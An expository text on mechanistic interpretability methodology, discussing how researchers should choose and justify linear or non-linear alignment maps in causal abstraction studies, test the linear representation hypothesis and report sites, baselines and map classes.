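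Under this advice, researchers give reasons that others can examine instead of relying on a general belief about networks. The architecture gives a strong reason to use a linear map for the choice between two fixed answers just before the unembedding. The evidence is against using one for a single symbol among many that a small recurrent network packs into one vector. But researchers can still choose the class of maps after seeing the results, staying linear when the results support their preferred algorithm and moving to a richer class when they don't. To prevent this, they have to give their reason for linearity before the search.

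Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class C of translations. A network implements an algorithm relative to C if some translation in C turns the network into a system that has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. They reject the charge's premise that there is a single fact about whether a network implements an algorithm, which the right class of maps would reveal.

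The circuit for the four-object task computes L and the final answer but never R. If two neurons store L and the answer as 1 or −1, the answer is the product of L and R. The circuit then has the code (x, xy), where x is L and y is R, and no linear map gives R its own block. So the circuit does not implement the algorithm that computes L and R relative to linear maps, but it does relative to all invertible maps. Neither result depends on a guess about how circuits usually store information.

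This is a good defence of linearity as a convention. A claim that specifies its class of maps is no more arbitrary than a claim that no path of at most three steps connects two points in a graph. Three may be a poor limit for some purposes, but choosing it doesn't make the claim false or unclear.

Which class of maps to choose depends on the purpose. Geiger and colleagues think that any class is adequate for explaining one fully specified behaviour of one system, but that predicting new behaviour requires maps that pick out parts native to the system. They also consider restricting maps by a philosophical notion of naturalness or by an independent theory of what internal states represent, but note that both go beyond explanation in terms of intervention and control.

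The reply includes no defence of the empirical claim that linear subspaces are the parts of a network that predict its behaviour on new inputs, and whether that claim is true depends on the network. Defining implementation relative to a class of alignment maps answers the objection that the researcher has misapplied the definition, but anyone who takes a failed linear search to mean that the variable is absent is still arguing circularly.

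### Constraints from linguistic theory

The constraint can instead come from a theory of the task. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris argue that alignment maps are almost unconstrained and that linguistics can supply the missing constraints. They propose treating known linguistic rules as hypotheses about a model's internal causal structure, restricting the maps to subspaces consistent with those rules, and testing whether the subspaces are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. They also propose measuring how localised each representation is.

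One of their examples is nasal assimilation, in which a nasal consonant shifts towards the place in the mouth where the speaker makes the next consonant. The underlying form sen+ge becomes seŋge, where ŋ is the last sound of "sing", while sen+de stays sende. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should produce senge, and switching it on where it does not belong should produce seŋde. No speaker would normally produce either form, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

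Their example of vowel harmony, a rule that makes the vowels in a word match, shows a limit of IIA. They predict that switching the feature on or off leaves the output kitapta unchanged, even though an internal variable should change if the model encodes harmony. A test that scores only final outputs cannot tell a successful intervention here from one that did nothing. Researchers would have to measure the internal variable, or find words in which the rule affects the output.

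The proposal is most useful for choosing variables and predicting the effects of interventions. English has no rule that a subject's gender sets the number of the verb, so a linguist would not have proposed the variable behind the parasitic agreement experiment. But arithmetic does include a carry, so a researcher relying on theory would have approved that variable in advance. A rule about consonants does not determine whether a network stores them in perpendicular subspaces, oblique ones or curved coordinates, so a researcher who accepts the proposal still has to choose a class of maps.

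A failure would also be ambiguous, because a model can produce the right forms without following the linguist's rule. The theory therefore provides algorithms to test, but failing the test does not show that a model's encoding is non-linear.

### Making the commitment testable

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question, because the answer depends on the model, the layer, the feature and the inputs. They replace it with a condition that a researcher can check. A feature with value y is linearly represented at a given site if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

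E[ loss(Wh + b, y) ] ≤ ε.

The average is taken over a stated set of inputs, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. A separate condition for showing that the model uses the representation is that editing it must change the output in the way expected from a change in the feature.

Their definition applies the condition on use only to features that already meet the condition on linear reading. This is too strict for alignment maps, because swapping a coordinate can work even when no linear probe can read it. For example, the coordinate might be 0 for "true" and either 1 or −1 for "false". A suitable commitment would be that some linear block of at most K dimensions reaches an IIA of at least 1 − ε on new pairs that also differ in the other variables.

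The claim has to include the limit K, because otherwise a defender can answer every failure by proposing a larger block. The variable has to stay fixed for the same reason. Replacing "black" with "mine" in the Othello model did not support the original claim that the model encodes colour linearly.

The interpretation of a statistical test of linearity depends on which hypothesis the test rejects. Lee and colleagues describe one study that found embeddings to be more linearly organised by attributes such as age and occupation than they would be if the attributes were shuffled. This result rejects the hypothesis that embeddings and attributes are unrelated, but it does not establish that the relation is linear, since a partly curved code could also be more linearly organised than the shuffled version.

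A direct test compares linear and non-linear maps, as Sutter and colleagues suggest. For a fair comparison, both classes need the same block size, training pairs, tuning effort and baselines. The baselines are an untrained copy of the network, inputs of a new kind, and a control in which the researcher replaces the variable's proposed effect with an arbitrary one. A higher score from the non-linear maps is not enough, because it could come from a parasite or from the map doing the computation itself.

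Before running the comparison, the researcher should write down what would count against linearity. For a yes-or-no variable, the statement might be:

1. No linear block of up to 64 dimensions, orthogonal or oblique, exceeds 80% IIA on new inputs.
2. A non-linear map with at most two reversible layers exceeds 95% on the same inputs.
3. That non-linear map stays near chance on an untrained copy, and also fails when the researcher trains it to produce an arbitrary effect.

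The numbers are examples, and a different task may need different ones. If all three results occur, the researcher should drop the claim that the network encodes this variable linearly at this site. If only the first occurs, the variable may be absent, or the search may have failed.

Comparisons between linear and non-linear maps are hard to interpret without a statement of what a linear result shows. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a linear map tracked the model's ability during training, while IIA with the most complex non-linear map stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards the linear representation hypothesis because of this result, but they could not formally justify the inference.

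Even a commitment that survives such a test applies to only one model. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe does not change while researchers collect evidence about it. Language models go out of date, and their successors may have different training data and architectures. Earlier successes can raise the expected probability q for a new model, but the new model still needs its own test.

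### What to report

Yao and colleagues propose that a study of representations should state what kind of mathematical object the study concerns, how the researchers obtained it, what they claim about it and where in the network they read it. A reader should be able to identify these choices from the claim without reconstructing the code, but the proposal does not require technical notation. For a linear alignment map, their proposal and the results above suggest the following.

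| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Site | The model and training checkpoint, the token position, the layer and the exact point within it |
| Variable and inputs | The algorithm, the variable and how the researcher drew the pairs |
| Map class | Orthogonal, oblique or another class, and how the researcher built the matrix |
| Dimension | The block size, every size tried and the rule for choosing |
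| Inner product | The ordinary dot product, whitening or another choice, including any earlier processing |
| Baselines | IIA on an untrained copy, for random blocks and on the control with an arbitrary effect |
| Status of linearity | Convention or commitment, with the reason for any commitment |

The inner product is the easiest item to overlook. Yao and colleagues point out that the common versions of the linear representation hypothesis do not need one. Researchers usually introduce it when they report angles, lengths or principal components as evidence. An orthogonal search also requires an inner product, because orthogonality is defined in terms of one. Inner products can also be introduced before the search. If a researcher keeps only the directions of greatest variance before fitting an oblique map, that selection depends on lengths, and the map cannot recover the discarded directions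 even though it is not required to be orthogonal.

Naming the exact site also prevents the common mistake of assuming that a subspace fitted in one layer applies to another. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions in every layer, so a subspace fitted in layer 10 can be applied in layer 20 without causing an error. Yao and colleagues note that equal size does not make the coordinates equivalent. A failure in layer 20 may mean only that the variable is encoded in different directions there, so the researcher should fit a new map for that layer.

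A report should give the narrowest class of maps that succeeded or the widest class that failed, because a success also holds for any broader class and a failure for any narrower one. A block that works under an orthogonal map also counts as an oblique block and as a non-linear one. If all oblique maps fail, orthogonal maps will fail too, but oblique maps may still work when all orthogonal maps fail. "We found no linear representation" is therefore too strong a claim after a search limited to rotations.

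A hypothetical negative result might read: "At the last token after layer 20, orthogonal blocks of 1 to 64 dimensions reached at most 58% IIA on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%. We used the ordinary dot product and did not search oblique or non-linear maps. We treat linearity as a convention, so we do not conclude that the model lacks this variable." To conclude that the model does lack it, a researcher would have to give a reason for expecting a linear code at that site and evidence that the same search finds such variables when they are present.
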